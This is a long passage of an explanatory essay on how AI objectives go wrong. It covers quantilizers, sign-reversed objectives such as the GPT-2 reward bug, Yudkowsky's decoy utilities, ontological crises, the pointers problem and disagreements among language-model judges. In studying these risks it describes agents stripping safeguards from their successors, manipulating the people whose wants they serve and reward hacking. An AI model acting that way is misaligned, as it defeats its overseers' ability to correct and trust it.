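*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) identified another condition for a quantilizer's guarantee. The utility function may overrate actions by any amount, but there must be a limit on how much it underrates them. Suppose a grower inspects the heater for gas leaks once in a hundred nights. The utility function gives no credit for this and deducts points for the work, so the inspection ranks near the bottom. These rare inspections keep the grower's habits safe on average, but a quantilizer drops them. With no limit on underrating, only exact imitation has a guarantee. If the designers instead know a limit on overrating but not on underrating, either pure imitation or pure maximising gives the best guarantee, never a quantilizer in between.

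Carey also compared the methods on three video games and simulated control tasks, using human play as the trusted distribution. In all three, the maximisers reached high proxy scores but did badly at the intended task, and the quantilizers did better. A quantilizer with q at 1 per cent also clearly beat plain imitation at making a one-legged robot hop, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at driving a car up a hill and at pinball. Pinball was the only task where the theory offered a useful guarantee. The quantilizers were neural networks trained on a few hundred or a few thousand human attempts, so they only approximated the distribution in the proof. With q at 1 per cent, a quantilizer would have fewer than four of the 380 recorded pinball games to learn from.

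## Reversing the sign of an objective

With independent random errors, an agent at worst chooses about as well as chance. A reversed sign can make it do much worse, because it then seeks the outcome with the lowest intended utility. Its regret is the difference in intended utility between the best and worst outcomes it can reach, which is the most that any error can cause.

The more accurate the rest of the objective is, the worse the result. The agent described earlier chooses from a million options whose true values follow a bell curve around 0. This table shows the expected true value of its choice.

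| Scores | Correct sign | Reversed sign |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 4.9 | −4.9 |
| With normal errors | 3.4 | −3.4 |
| With heavy-tailed errors | 0.06 | −0.06 |

If an objective is so noisy that maximising it achieves almost nothing, reversing it does almost no harm. But reversing an exact objective does as much harm as maximising it would have done good, and a computer can store the sign in a single bit. An essay on the website Reducing Suffering applies this to human values by imagining an AI with a perfect description of what people value and a stray minus sign, in which case making the description more accurate makes the future worse.

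A machine that maximised the exact opposite of human values would have a reason to keep people alive and in pain, and it would learn from the description of those values what people most want to avoid. Most wrong goals would give a machine no such reason. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips, for example, might kill everyone for raw materials.

A small error can also reverse a human instruction. In 2016 hackers sent a fake security warning to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, and an aide asked the campaign's IT staff whether it was real. Charles Delavan replied that it was "legitimate", although he had meant to type "illegitimate", and the hackers got into the account. As Reducing Suffering points out, a reply of pure gibberish would have done no harm.

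### The GPT-2 bug

The AI company OpenAI made a mistake of this kind while training GPT-2, an early language model. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, wanted it to continue passages from books in a cheerful tone. People picked the most positive of four continuations, and a reward model r learned to predict their choices. Training then maximised

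R = r − β × ln(π/ρ).

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to a continuation, ρ is the probability that the original model gives to it, and β sets the strength of the KL penalty. The raters judged only style, so the team relied on this penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. A model trained without the penalty produced strings of repeated words.

A reorganisation of the code introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Reversing the whole of R would normally produce gibberish, because it turns the penalty for leaving the original model into a bonus. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty itself, so the two reversals cancelled out and it remained a penalty.

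| What training maximises | Text it favours |
|---|---|
| r − β ln(π/ρ), as intended | Positive and fluent |
| −r + β ln(π/ρ), the whole of R reversed | Gibberish |
| r + β ln(π/ρ), only the penalty reversed | Gibberish |
| −r − β ln(π/ρ), the bug | Negative and fluent |

OpenAI never published the faulty code. *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, a video script about the incident, suggests that someone deleted a minus sign from code that the program used for both the penalty and the total.

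Under the buggy objective, the best policy gives each continuation a probability proportional to ρ × e^(−r/β). It therefore favours the text raters would like least among those GPT-2 might plausibly have written.

The raters' instructions determined what GPT-2 wrote after the sign was reversed. Raters were to choose the most positive and happy continuation, but to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content as strongly negative, even if its attitude was positive. The reward model therefore learned to give such content very low scores. Reversing the sign made those scores the highest, and GPT-2 soon wrote nothing but explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. If the instructions had not mentioned such content, the reversed model might have written gloomy stories instead.

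The researchers were asleep while the model trained, so they noticed the problem only after training had finished. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) suggests that letting any rater halt the training, as Toyota's Andon cord lets workers stop a production line, could have prevented this. The writer adds that if raters had kept judging new samples during the run, their low ratings would have taught the reward model more about what they disliked and made the output worse.

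The incident shows that a sign error can leave a system's abilities intact. The output that Ziegler and colleagues call "maximally bad" was bad only by the standards of a reward model trained to recognise cheerful prose, so the incident doesn't show what reversing a full description of human values would do.

Researchers can also reverse an objective on purpose. *Dual use of artificial intelligence powered drug discovery* describes a demonstration, published in 2022, in which a company inverted the toxicity score in its drug-design software. The software then proposed harmful compounds.

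### Yudkowsky's separation principle

In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky proposes that designers keep an AI's design far from any design that would lead to a fate worse than death. He calls this danger a hyperexistential risk, and counts an outcome as worse than death if it is worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips.

An AI that maximises an exact statement V of human values violates this principle, because one that maximises −V is a very similar design. Even if the sign never changes, the statement creates a second danger, because anyone who wants to extort something from the AI can threaten to bring about the outcome that V ranks lowest.

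Yudkowsky doesn't think designers can keep a powerful AI far from ordinary catastrophes, because any AI strong enough to save the world is close in design to one that would destroy it. Designers have to prevent the errors that would turn one into the other, as they do with calculators. Nobody worries that a calculator that adds 17 and 17 to get 34 closely resembles one that gets −34. But few designs lead to fates worse than death, so it may be possible to keep an AI far from all of those designs.

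Designers can try to do this by adding a decoy. They give the AI the utility function U = V + W, where W assigns an enormous penalty to something meaningless, such as a piece of paper with a particular string of characters on it. If the sign of U flips, the AI fills the universe with those pieces of paper, and everyone dies but nobody is tortured. The numbers below are invented, with death set at 0 on the scale of V.

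| Outcome | V | W | U = V + W | −U | −V + W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People flourish | 100 | 0 | 100 | −100 | −100 |
| Everyone dies and paper fills the universe | 0 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 | −1,000 |
| Endless torment | −500 | 0 | −500 | 500 | 500 |

Yudkowsky rejects this version because an agent that can reflect on its own design would remove the decoy. The agent would realise that nobody would make such papers unless its utility function referred to them, so it would leave W out of any successor it built.

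The table shows why the agent would be right to do so by its own standards. Suppose it thinks its successor's sign will flip with probability p. A flipped successor that keeps W produces the paper universe, which the agent scores at −1,000, while one without W produces torment, which the agent scores at −500. Deleting W therefore raises expected U by 500p points but lowers the designers' expected V by the same amount. This conflict is unavoidable, since the decoy works only if U ranks it below torment. An agent that maximised V alone would share its designers' reason for adding a decoy to its successor, but the successor would then have a reason to remove it.

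Yudkowsky's patch is to choose a decoy event that people don't care about but that would happen at least once anyway. The agent then has a reason to keep W, because its successor needs W to prevent those events. The designers must set the weight so that the successor spends only a little effort preventing them. If p is one in a million, deleting W gains only 0.0005 points, so preventing the natural events only has to be worth slightly more than that. But the agent could do better by limiting the total penalty in its successor's W. The successor would still prevent the few natural events, but a flipped successor would no longer prefer the decoy to torment.

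Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has suggested multiplying the objective by X, a trivial quantity that the agent can set to 1 or −1, instead of adding to it. The intended score lies between 0 and 1. A maximiser sets X to 1 and an agent with the sign reversed sets X to −1, but both make the score as high as possible, so they create the same world except for X. However, the problem of reflection returns. By the original agent's standards, the reversed agent's good world is worth −1, whereas a world with a score of 0 is worth 0, so the original agent has a reason to remove X from its successor.

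Yudkowsky's deeper solution is never to give an early, limited AI a complete account of human values, and above all to leave out whatever people consider worse than death. The AI would carry out particular tasks and avoid all side effects its operators had not approved, so it wouldn't need a description of the worst ones. If people train it with labelled examples, they should give death and everything worse than death the same label. Reversing the sign would then not make torment score higher than paperclips. For the same reason, Yudkowsky argues that early systems should not try to learn human values in general.

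### Objections to leaving out the worst outcomes

One reader on Arbital, the website that hosted the proposal, doubts that an AI can learn what people value without learning what they disvalue. For example, to learn whether someone values being free of pain, it has to compare that state with being in pain. GPT-2's reward model illustrates the difficulty, since it learned what raters disliked most from the same comparisons that taught it to recognise cheerful text.

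Using a single label for death and fates worse than death avoids some of these comparisons, because the evaluator then contains no ranking of those fates. An AI that has read widely will still know what people dread, and Yudkowsky accepts that an unlucky error might connect the objective to the information missing from the evaluator.

Another Arbital reader objects that an AI without this ranking can't choose between bad and worse outcomes. It would be indifferent between extinction and endless torment, and it would refuse to help a severely ill person who begged to die. This would be a serious defect in an AI that governed the world by itself, but it matters less for the limited systems Yudkowsky has in mind, because their operators can make such choices.

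Anirandis, a member of the forum LessWrong, raised an objection to the decoy that doesn't depend on reflection. The error might reverse V but not W, in which case the agent avoids the paper and chooses torment (last column of the table). A decoy therefore protects only against errors that happen after the program has added V and W. If V comes from a separate reward model, an error inside that model would bypass the decoy.

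### Goals that mention the agent itself

The table treats −V as a definite function, which is correct if V scores only states of the world. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has pointed out that reversal becomes ambiguous when an agent's goals refer to the agent. Suppose an agent values honesty and wants those who share its values to thrive and everyone else to suffer. After the reversal, it wants those who share its values to suffer.

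If "its values" means the values the agent had before the reversal, the reversed agent wants honest people to suffer. If it means the agent's current values, the people who share them are dishonest, so the agent wants dishonest people to suffer and honest people to thrive. The same sign reversal can therefore produce opposite behaviour, depending on how the agent interprets a word that refers to the agent.

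### How likely a pure reversal is

Most sign errors in a program do not reverse the whole objective. In the greenhouse rule, the signs for the surviving crop, the fuel and the work of laying cloth could each flip separately.

| Sign reversed | The agent's choice | Utility lost |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel charge | Heater | 0 |
| Cloth charge | Cloth | 8.5 |
| Crop | Nothing | 20 |
| All three | Nothing | 20 |

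Other sign errors stop a system from working. Many learning systems get a bonus for trying new things, and a system that gets a penalty instead may never learn anything. If a sign flip inside the planner makes useful intermediate steps look bad, the agent will be incompetent as well as malicious.

A complete reversal is also one of the easiest errors to detect. It shows up as soon as the evaluator compares a healthy crop with a dead one, whereas random tests usually miss a single misscored outcome among a million.

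In *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, an online discussion prompted by the GPT-2 incident, one contributor estimated a chance of less than one in a million that an AI would start with no knowledge, train on the reverse of the intended objective, and kill everyone before its developers noticed. This contributor had made sign errors many times, and the system had failed to learn. Even if it did learn, the contributor argued, it would misbehave long before it could hide this or resist being switched off. Another contributor estimated the risk at about 1 in 30,000, because the error had already happened once at a major AI company and future developers might be negligent or unlucky.

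The lower estimate explicitly excludes a system that is already capable when it receives its goal. This exception matters because GPT-2 could write fluently before its reward training began, and developers still train models on text first and on rewards later. Such a model can pursue a reversed reward competently from the start. But its behaviour changes gradually from something familiar, so people who look at samples during training should notice the change. In OpenAI's case, the researchers were asleep and the raters could not stop the run.

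Reversals after release are harder to rule out because some systems keep learning while people use them. Such a system can start to minimise its target long after passing every test if a programmer changes the meaning of a true-or-false field in a database but overlooks one program that reads it.

Training data can also reverse a preference without any error in the code. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports on reward models that researchers deliberately trained on 1,000 pairs of answers, with the harmful answer in each pair labelled as better. The models also came to prefer harmful answers in a separate set of about 800 pairs. Language models trained on the same 1,000 pairs changed much less.

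Reversals that affect single answers are probably more common. If an answer's reward is close to the current average, a small error can reverse the direction in which training pushes that answer. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a way to calculate, for each answer, the smallest change to the reward model's parameters that would reverse that direction. The true reward improved when training gave less weight to answers that such small changes could reverse.

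A very small chance of complete reversal can still matter if the outcome could become much worse. Reducing Suffering compares the goals of maximising paperclips and reducing suffering. The future will contain few paperclips by default, so an AI that minimises them instead removes almost nothing. But if the future would by default contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible, an AI that opposes suffering can prevent at most that millionth, while a reversed AI could create nearly all the rest. On these numbers, telling an AI to reduce suffering does more harm than good in expectation if the chance of a reversal exceeds one in a million.

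The essay calls this calculation simplistic, and the default level of suffering used in it is a guess. The two estimates from the online discussion, which fall on either side of the threshold, are also guesses. The precautions, at least, take little effort. The contributor who estimated 1 in 30,000 thought that another hour or so of reading the code would have caught OpenAI's bug. Reducing Suffering suggests having independent teams each write the utility function, so that a sign error by one team would show up as a disagreement.

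## Errors in what the objective's terms refer to

A utility function can go wrong even when its text hasn't changed. The greenhouse agent, for example, heated a bay full of weeds because its interpreter applied "crop" to anything green. This kind of error can be caused by a poor world model, or by a recent improvement to the model.

### The diamond maximiser

Yudkowsky's example is an agent that should turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond seems easy to define, as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. The article *ontology identification* gives the agent unlimited computing power, leaving only the difficulty of connecting the definition to the world. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* splits this difficulty into two cases. The programmers may not know what the universe is ultimately made of, and therefore what carbon is, or they may know exactly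 what diamond is but not how to find it inside the agent's model.

Identifying diamond in a model of the world is a problem even for AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its sensory data so far. Such a program may contain a detailed simulation of the world, but AIXI uses only its predictions of future inputs, and nobody has a general rule for determining how much diamond an arbitrary program simulates. If the programmers ask for pictures of diamonds instead, the agent can put pictures in front of its webcam.

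Suppose the programmers want the agent to make diamond and allow only models in which the world consists of indivisible atoms. The utility function counts atoms of type 6 (carbon) that are bonded to exactly four others. The agent then sees the results of nuclear physics experiments. None of its models contains a nucleus, so the simplest one that fits the results describes a vast computer, built from indivisible atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the output to the agent's webcam. The agent tries to make diamond in the imaginary universe outside that computer, and its behavior in our universe is hard to predict.

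Allowing models with quarks does not solve this by itself. Suppose the agent is 99.9999 per cent sure that it lives in a universe of quarks. Nothing in that universe counts as a type-6 object under its utility function, so every action scores 0 there and the universe has no effect on which action the agent chooses. The agent therefore bases all its decisions on the remaining one-in-a-million chance, and acts as if it were certain that it did not live in a universe of quarks.

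A person would redefine carbon as nuclei with six protons and carry on. The article calls this utility rebinding but gives no formula for it. A practical agent would probably need one long before any discovery in physics, because it may switch to a more efficient way of representing diamonds while its model of physics stays the same.

### Carrying a goal from an old model to a new one

If an agent's utility function scores states or objects in its model of the world, replacing that model can leave the function without a clear meaning. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) and proposed a procedure for handling it in models with a finite number of states. In each model, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other after action x, and a matrix A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each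 state. Subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models.

The procedure looks for a map φ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states, and a map ψ that goes the other way. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states that φ assigns to it. A good pair of maps lets each model do the other's work:

1. Translate a new state into the old model, apply an action there and translate the result back. The answer should be close to the new model's own prediction.
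2. Do the same starting from an old state.
3. Translate a state in either direction. The predicted sensor readings should stay about the same.

De Blanc measures each mismatch with the KL divergence D and searches for the maps that minimise the total:

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

De Blanc's example is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four places. It can step left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five places. The table shows the best map from ten runs of the search and the result of applying it to this goal and one other.

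| Place in the new model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching place in the old model | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally | 3 | 4 |
| Utility if the goal was old place 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility if the goal was old place 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The agent with de Blanc's goal goes to the right end, as one would hope. The other goal is less clear, because old place 3 was both third from the left and second from the right, and these are different places in the longer corridor. The map gives more weight to the place second from the right. If the designers wanted the agent beside a switch three places from the left-hand door, it will stand in the wrong spot, and it could not have detected the error from the two models.

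De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is impractical for large models. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same. Two further weaknesses follow from the definition. The procedure ignores the names of states by design, so it cannot distinguish two states that play the same role. If two greenhouse bays give identical sensor readings and a single action moves the agent from either one to the other, a map that swaps them fits perfectly, and the agent may tend the wrong bay even if the new model is an exact copy of the old. Because φ must match every new state to some old state, the procedure can also never yield the result that the thing the agent valued does not exist.

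### Values inside someone else's model

The agent in the corridor starts with a goal stated in its own model. Designers usually want an AI to pursue what people value, but people value things in their own models of the world. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth (2020) imagines a person as a textbook expected-utility maximiser whose utility depends on latent variables, which the person infers but never observes, such as whether a distant stranger is happy. The person wants the stranger to be happy, not just to believe that the stranger is happy, and may never find out.

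Someone might care about the happiness of ghosts. An AI that adopts this person's model of the world will make bad predictions, because there are no ghosts. An AI with a more accurate model may have no variable for ghosts' happiness. Wentworth's pointers problem is to find what, if anything, each latent variable in a person's model refers to in reality, and to define "refers to" precisely enough for an AI to use the result as an objective.

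Asking people what they prefer does not reliably avoid the problem. Suppose the AI shows someone pictures from different possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. They would give low ranks to worlds where mass graves appear in news photographs, but would overlook killings that the pictures did not show, so the AI might learn that people prefer massacres to stay out of the news. If the AI instead described its possible actions and asked for a ranking of those, people would have to predict the consequences themselves. Some actions would not fit their model of the world at all, just as a medieval farmer could not sensibly rank proposals for genetic engineering.

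Observing people's choices has a similar limit. Those choices reflect only their estimates of the world and the things they can affect, so an observer cannot learn anything from them about how much people care about strangers whose lives they will never affect.

Even when the AI has a matching concept, the designers must still get the objective to refer to it. An AI that predicts people well may have one variable for how happy they are and another for how happy they look. If the two nearly always agree in the training data, training may attach the objective to either.

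### Stable pointers

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, uses the phrase "stable pointers to value" for this problem as it affects an agent that can act on whatever its objective refers to. The agent may be able to change its own evaluator, or the people whose values it should serve. Whether it has a reason to do so depends on how it scores a plan:

- It can predict the future that the plan leads to and score that future with its present evaluator.
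- It can predict what score its evaluator will give later, after the plan has run.

The two methods give the same answer as long as no plan changes the evaluator. But suppose that on a frosty night the greenhouse agent could leave the heater off and relabel the hardy weeds as "crop".

| Plan | Score from the present evaluator | Predicted later score |
|---|---|---|
| Run the heater | 90 | 90 |
| Leave it off and relabel the weeds | 0 | 100 |

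An agent that chooses actions by predicting its later scores relabels the weeds as tomatoes, but one that judges outcomes with its present evaluator runs the heater. By that evaluator's standards, relabelling the weeds would still leave a greenhouse full of dead tomatoes.

An agent that uses its present evaluator also keeps any mistakes the evaluator already contains. Designers who cannot write down everything they value may therefore prefer an objective that refers to a person, such as "whatever the grower wants". But then even the present evaluator gives a high score to a future in which the agent has persuaded the grower to want weeds.

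Changing the objective to "whatever the grower wants today" removes that incentive if the agent treats today's wants as a fact it can learn about but not alter. The agent still has to learn those wants from what the grower says and does tomorrow, and must allow for its own influence on that evidence. To do this, it needs an accurate account of how the grower's wants lead to words and actions, so it again has to find the right variable in someone else's model.

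### Model splintering

A concept can also lose its meaning through much smaller changes than a revolution in physics. Stuart Armstrong calls this model splintering. He defines a model as a set of features, the range of situations where it applies, and the probabilities that connect the features. A better model may add features, and a reward written in the old features can then have several extensions that agree on every old situation. The reward splinters if it has no natural extension, or if two natural extensions disagree about situations that might occur.

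Suppose a grower trains a sorting robot in a season when every ripe tomato is both red and soft. The next season's plants include a yellow variety that softens as it ripens and a red one that stays firm. The rules "pick the red ones" and "pick the soft ones" both match all of the first season's labels, but they give different results for the new varieties.

The definition depends heavily on the word "natural". The rule "pick the red ones, except the third tomato in crate 12" also fits the old labels if that tomato is new. If such rules counted as natural, every reward would splinter whenever anything new appeared. Armstrong therefore requires extensions to be simple, but leaves open how to measure simplicity and how much disagreement to allow.

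He also warns against checking only the latest change to the model. Suppose the robot starts with only a camera, so "red" is the obvious rule, and gets a touch sensor after the second season has begun. If it compares its new model with the camera-only one, it finds no ambiguity and keeps picking red tomatoes. Only a comparison with the original season, when red and soft always went together, would reveal that the grower might have meant either.

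### Re-deriving the concept

One proposed answer is for the agent to keep valuing the same thing under its new description. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* gives the example of someone who values warmth for its own sake and learns that heat is the disordered motion of particles. It recommends that this person conclude that hot water still contains heat, and that heat turned out to have parts, rather than despair that the universe contains no real heat. By default, whatever a valued thing consists of inherits its value.

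The default gives less guidance when the old theory was false. Suppose the same person had believed that heat is a fluid called caloric, which does not exist, and had come to value caloric. The person could give up the value, or look for whatever most resembles caloric, which might be electricity. They could also go back to the liking for warmth they had before they met the theory, and work forward again from there. Each choice is consistent once made, but Arbital favors going back because the attachment to caloric came from a factual mistake.

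People can go back to feelings that are older than their theories. A maximiser whose utility function mentions only caloric has no such feelings, so its designers would have to store the examples or reasons that led them to the concept. Going back can also discard good values. Arbital points out that Christian beliefs about souls helped bring about opposition to slavery, so a method that discarded every value with a factual mistake in its history might discard the belief that everyone has rights.

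### Extending concepts cautiously

Armstrong suggests that an agent should become more conservative when its reward splinters. It could ask its operators, take only actions that do well on every natural reading of the reward, or try to keep the world in a state where the readings agree.

When the diamond maximiser discovers carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, it can easily avoid deciding whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. It can make its diamonds from carbon-12 and lose very little. *Ontology identification* compares this question to whether a chimpanzee is a person, since chimpanzees have some of the mental abilities that people have and lack others. The question about chimpanzees is harder to avoid. If a drug trial would kill 150 chimpanzees and save 100 people, the decision to run it could depend on whether chimpanzees count as people.

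| | If chimpanzees count as people | If they do not | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths with the trial | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Deaths without it | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Deaths above the better option, with the trial | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Deaths above the better option, without it | 0 | 100 | 100 |

An agent that minimises the worst-case number of deaths cancels the trial, while one that minimises the worst-case loss compared with the better option goes ahead. Both are cautious and differ only in where they set each reading's zero. The two readings don't determine where the zero should be, because adding a constant to a utility function doesn't change the preferences it represents. Caution is a good policy where a safe option exists, but here the choice of cautious rule decides a moral question.

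The agent could leave the decision to its programmers, if it can identify them. If its objective defined programmers as things made of carbon atoms, the same crisis that left it unable to identify diamond would leave it unable to identify them too.

### Relying on shared concepts

The pointers problem would be much easier if different learners arrived at the same concepts, and Wentworth gives some reason to expect that they do. Trees share a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, so an observer can learn something about other trees by examining one. An alien or an AI with a very different model could notice the same pattern, because it is useful for prediction. Designers might then be able to look for the concept "tree" in an AI's model and attach the objective to it.

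A difficulty for this hope is that learners may share a concept only to the extent that they are trying to predict the same things. A learner that predicts chemical reactions should group carbon-14 with carbon-12, because the two bond in the same way, but one that predicts radiation should keep them apart, because only carbon-14 is radioactive. Both groupings are real patterns in the world, and a designer who wants diamonds for jewellery needs the one that separates the two isotopes.

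*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) reports a small experiment in which two language models, DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o-mini, each looked at the same set of people's choices between chatbot answers and wrote principles to explain them. The two lists of principles predicted new choices almost equally well, with 65.7 and 66.0 per cent accuracy, but their content differed substantially. The researchers picked this pair because the accuracies matched, and both lists left about a third of the choices unexplained. The result is good evidence that such data does not determine which principles people had in mind, though the two models might have agreed if they had been given richer data.

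### Goals written in ordinary language

Developers now write many of their systems' objectives in ordinary language. In constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a language model judges answers against a list of written principles, and its judgements help to train another model. The judging model has learned from human writing what words such as "harm" usually mean. The designers therefore do not have to identify carbon atoms in an arbitrary program, but they do depend on how the model interprets the principles.

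He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, put GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary lift and gave it Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm through inaction. After a passenger told it about a deadly virus and a lockdown, GPT-4 shut a couple in the lift to keep them safe. It let them out when told that some time had passed, on the grounds that holding them longer might do more harm than good.

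The team then tested 56 rules adapted from the constitution for Anthropic's model Claude. Five openly available language models judged whether answers in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule about showing "a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85 per cent of conversations.

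Unanimity among five judges is a demanding standard, since judges who each independently departed from the common view just 13 per cent of the time would fail to be unanimous in half of all cases. But He and colleagues also found a pattern in the disagreements. When instructions to read a rule narrowly and broadly led to opposite verdicts, the verdicts the models gave without such instructions tended to match the broad reading. The strength of this tendency varied between models, and they read a few rules mostly narrowly.

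Stronger models reading a much longer document also disagree. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025), three leading models used OpenAI's full specification of how its models should behave to judge the same 5,000 answers from OpenAI models. Claude 4 Sonnet found problems in 48.1 per cent of the answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 36.5 per cent and OpenAI's o3 in 35.5 per cent. On average, two judges agreed about 72 per cent of the time. Flagging answers at random at these rates would have produced 52 per cent agreement, so the judges achieved about 42 per cent of the possible improvement over chance.

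In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the answer supplied one. o3 judged that the answer complied because it contained nothing false. Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out two well-established theories broke the requirement to be factually accurate. None of the three judges was consistently the strictest. The conversations were generated to force a choice between two values, so disagreement is probably lower in everyday use.

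These differences seem systematic rather than random. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that individual models were reasonably consistent across languages but disagreed substantially with one another. Random errors in interpretation would partly cancel out over many judgements, but training on one model's judgements passes on that model's interpretation.

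A constitution can therefore affect different systems differently. In *MedConstBench* (2026), a test of medical ethics, one constitution worked best for eight of ten models on a set of dilemmas, but it lowered the score of the small model Llama-3-8B from 1.57 to 1.25. This might be because Llama-3-8B interpreted the text differently, or just because a small model has difficulty following a long instruction.

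### Making the text more precise

Longer definitions can remove much of the disagreement. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) defines each of three kinds of harmful content in its own document, with decision rules, exceptions and worked examples. The harassment document is more than 300 lines long. Whenever models from different companies disagreed about a conversation, Berlin and Swanda traced the disagreement to a gap in the document and added a ruling.

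Six models then labelled 1,200 conversations per category that had not been used to write the documents. With one-paragraph definitions, pairs of models disagreed on between 2 and 66 conversations per 1,000. With the detailed documents, the rate fell below 3 per 1,000 for several of the most capable models, and the largest reduction was 57-fold. The smallest OpenAI model still disagreed about ten times as often as the larger OpenAI models.

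People benefit less from so much detail. Three human raters using the document on non-violent crime disagreed about the user's intent in 301 of every 1,000 conversations, compared with 84 for three models. For harassment, the rates were close, at 43 for the human raters and 38 for the models. Berlin and Swanda attribute some of the human errors to raters reacting to alarming words instead of applying the written rules.

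Models that learned from much the same text can agree on a misreading, and comparing them with each other will not reveal it. The low rates are also averages over mostly ordinary conversations, so they do not guarantee low rates in the unusual cases that a maximiser would seek out.

A less laborious remedy is to tell the models how to interpret the rules. He and colleagues took the five rules that had caused the most disagreement and tried twelve instructions modelled on the principles that judges use to read statutes. For all five rules, disagreement was highest, or nearly highest, when the models were given no instruction. But only a few of the instructions reduced disagreement over the rule on humanity's benefit. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) recommends adding a body of human decisions on particular cases, because a principle such as "do what is good for humanity" leaves the AI to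 decide what it means. Decided cases work like the stored examples that would let an agent re-derive a concept, but the agent must still judge which of them a new case resembles.

### When the designers meant nothing definite

All these remedies assume that the text has an intended meaning to recover. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) questions this assumption with the example of an American judge who consulted a language model about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". The word can mean changing the look of land, looking after plants or altering an environment. All three fit ordinary usage, so a model that picks one may not have misread the text.

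If the designers of an AI never decided what a term covers, their intended utility U has no value for the disputed cases, so the difference between U′ and U is undefined there. The model's reading then decides those cases, though nobody chose it deliberately. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to find such cases. A varied group of raters is asked whether a policy permits a particular case and whether it prohibits it. If a school bans AI for homework and a student uses AI to quiz herself, a rater may answer no to both questions, which counts as half a vote for permission. If the average vote is x, the case's ambiguity is 4x(1 − x), which is 0 when everyone gives the same definite verdict, 0.64 when they split 80 to 20, and 1 when they split evenly or when nobody can tell.

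Dong and colleagues studied two large public discussions, using language models to simulate the raters, and found that more ambiguous statements did not attract broader support. They were testing the usual argument for leaving a term vague, which is that people who disagree about details can still support the same text.

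## Plans that exploit mistakes in the evaluator

An evaluator can interpret every term correctly and still return the wrong number for a few inputs. The greenhouse agent's scoring program was accurate for ordinary nights but gave 140 points to a plan that heated the greenhouse to 60 °C. A planner that compares all possible plans will choose that one, because no correct score is above 100.

### A correct program on faulty hardware

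Even if designers specify exactly what they want and code it without a single bug, the evaluator can still make mistakes, because it runs on a physical machine and machines occasionally produce wrong results. Participants in a 2021 online discussion considered an evaluator that gives every description of a possible world its correct score, between 0 and 1, with one exception. Processing that description triggers a hardware fault, and the evaluator returns 999,999,999.

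A simple planner goes through the plans one at a time and keeps the best so far. If it evaluates the plan that leads to the faulty description, it will keep that plan to the end and carry it out, whatever the plan does. The agent has not tampered with anything, and its code does not change. The written utility matches the intended utility, but the computed utility differs from both on one input.

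The main reply was that a planner cannot target such a fault, because it gives the evaluator a description and gets back a number. Whether a fault occurs depends on the machine's circuits and what the machine was doing just before, and the planner searches over neither. To look for faults deliberately, it would have to analyse the hardware as well as call the function.

A planner can still trigger a fault by accident if it searches enough. Suppose that one description in a trillion triggers a fault and the planner evaluates descriptions at random.

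| Plans evaluated | Chance of at least one fault |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.0001% |
| 1 billion | 0.1% |
| 1 trillion | 63% |
| 10 trillion | 99.995% |

In practice the chance is probably much lower. Most hardware faults crash the program or damage something unimportant, and few would leave it running with an enormous score. Efficient planners also start from plans that score well and try variations, rather than searching at random, so nothing leads them to the faulty description if the scores around it are normal. One participant attributed at least 80 per cent of the risk of a misaligned AI to nobody working out how to build an aligned one, and most of the rest to mistakes in training or code.

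As another participant pointed out, an agent would prefer to fix such a fault, but only until it finds the plan that the evaluator overrates, because the evaluator then ranks that plan above any repair. A more capable agent would find both the repair and the overrated plan sooner.

### Redundancy and verification

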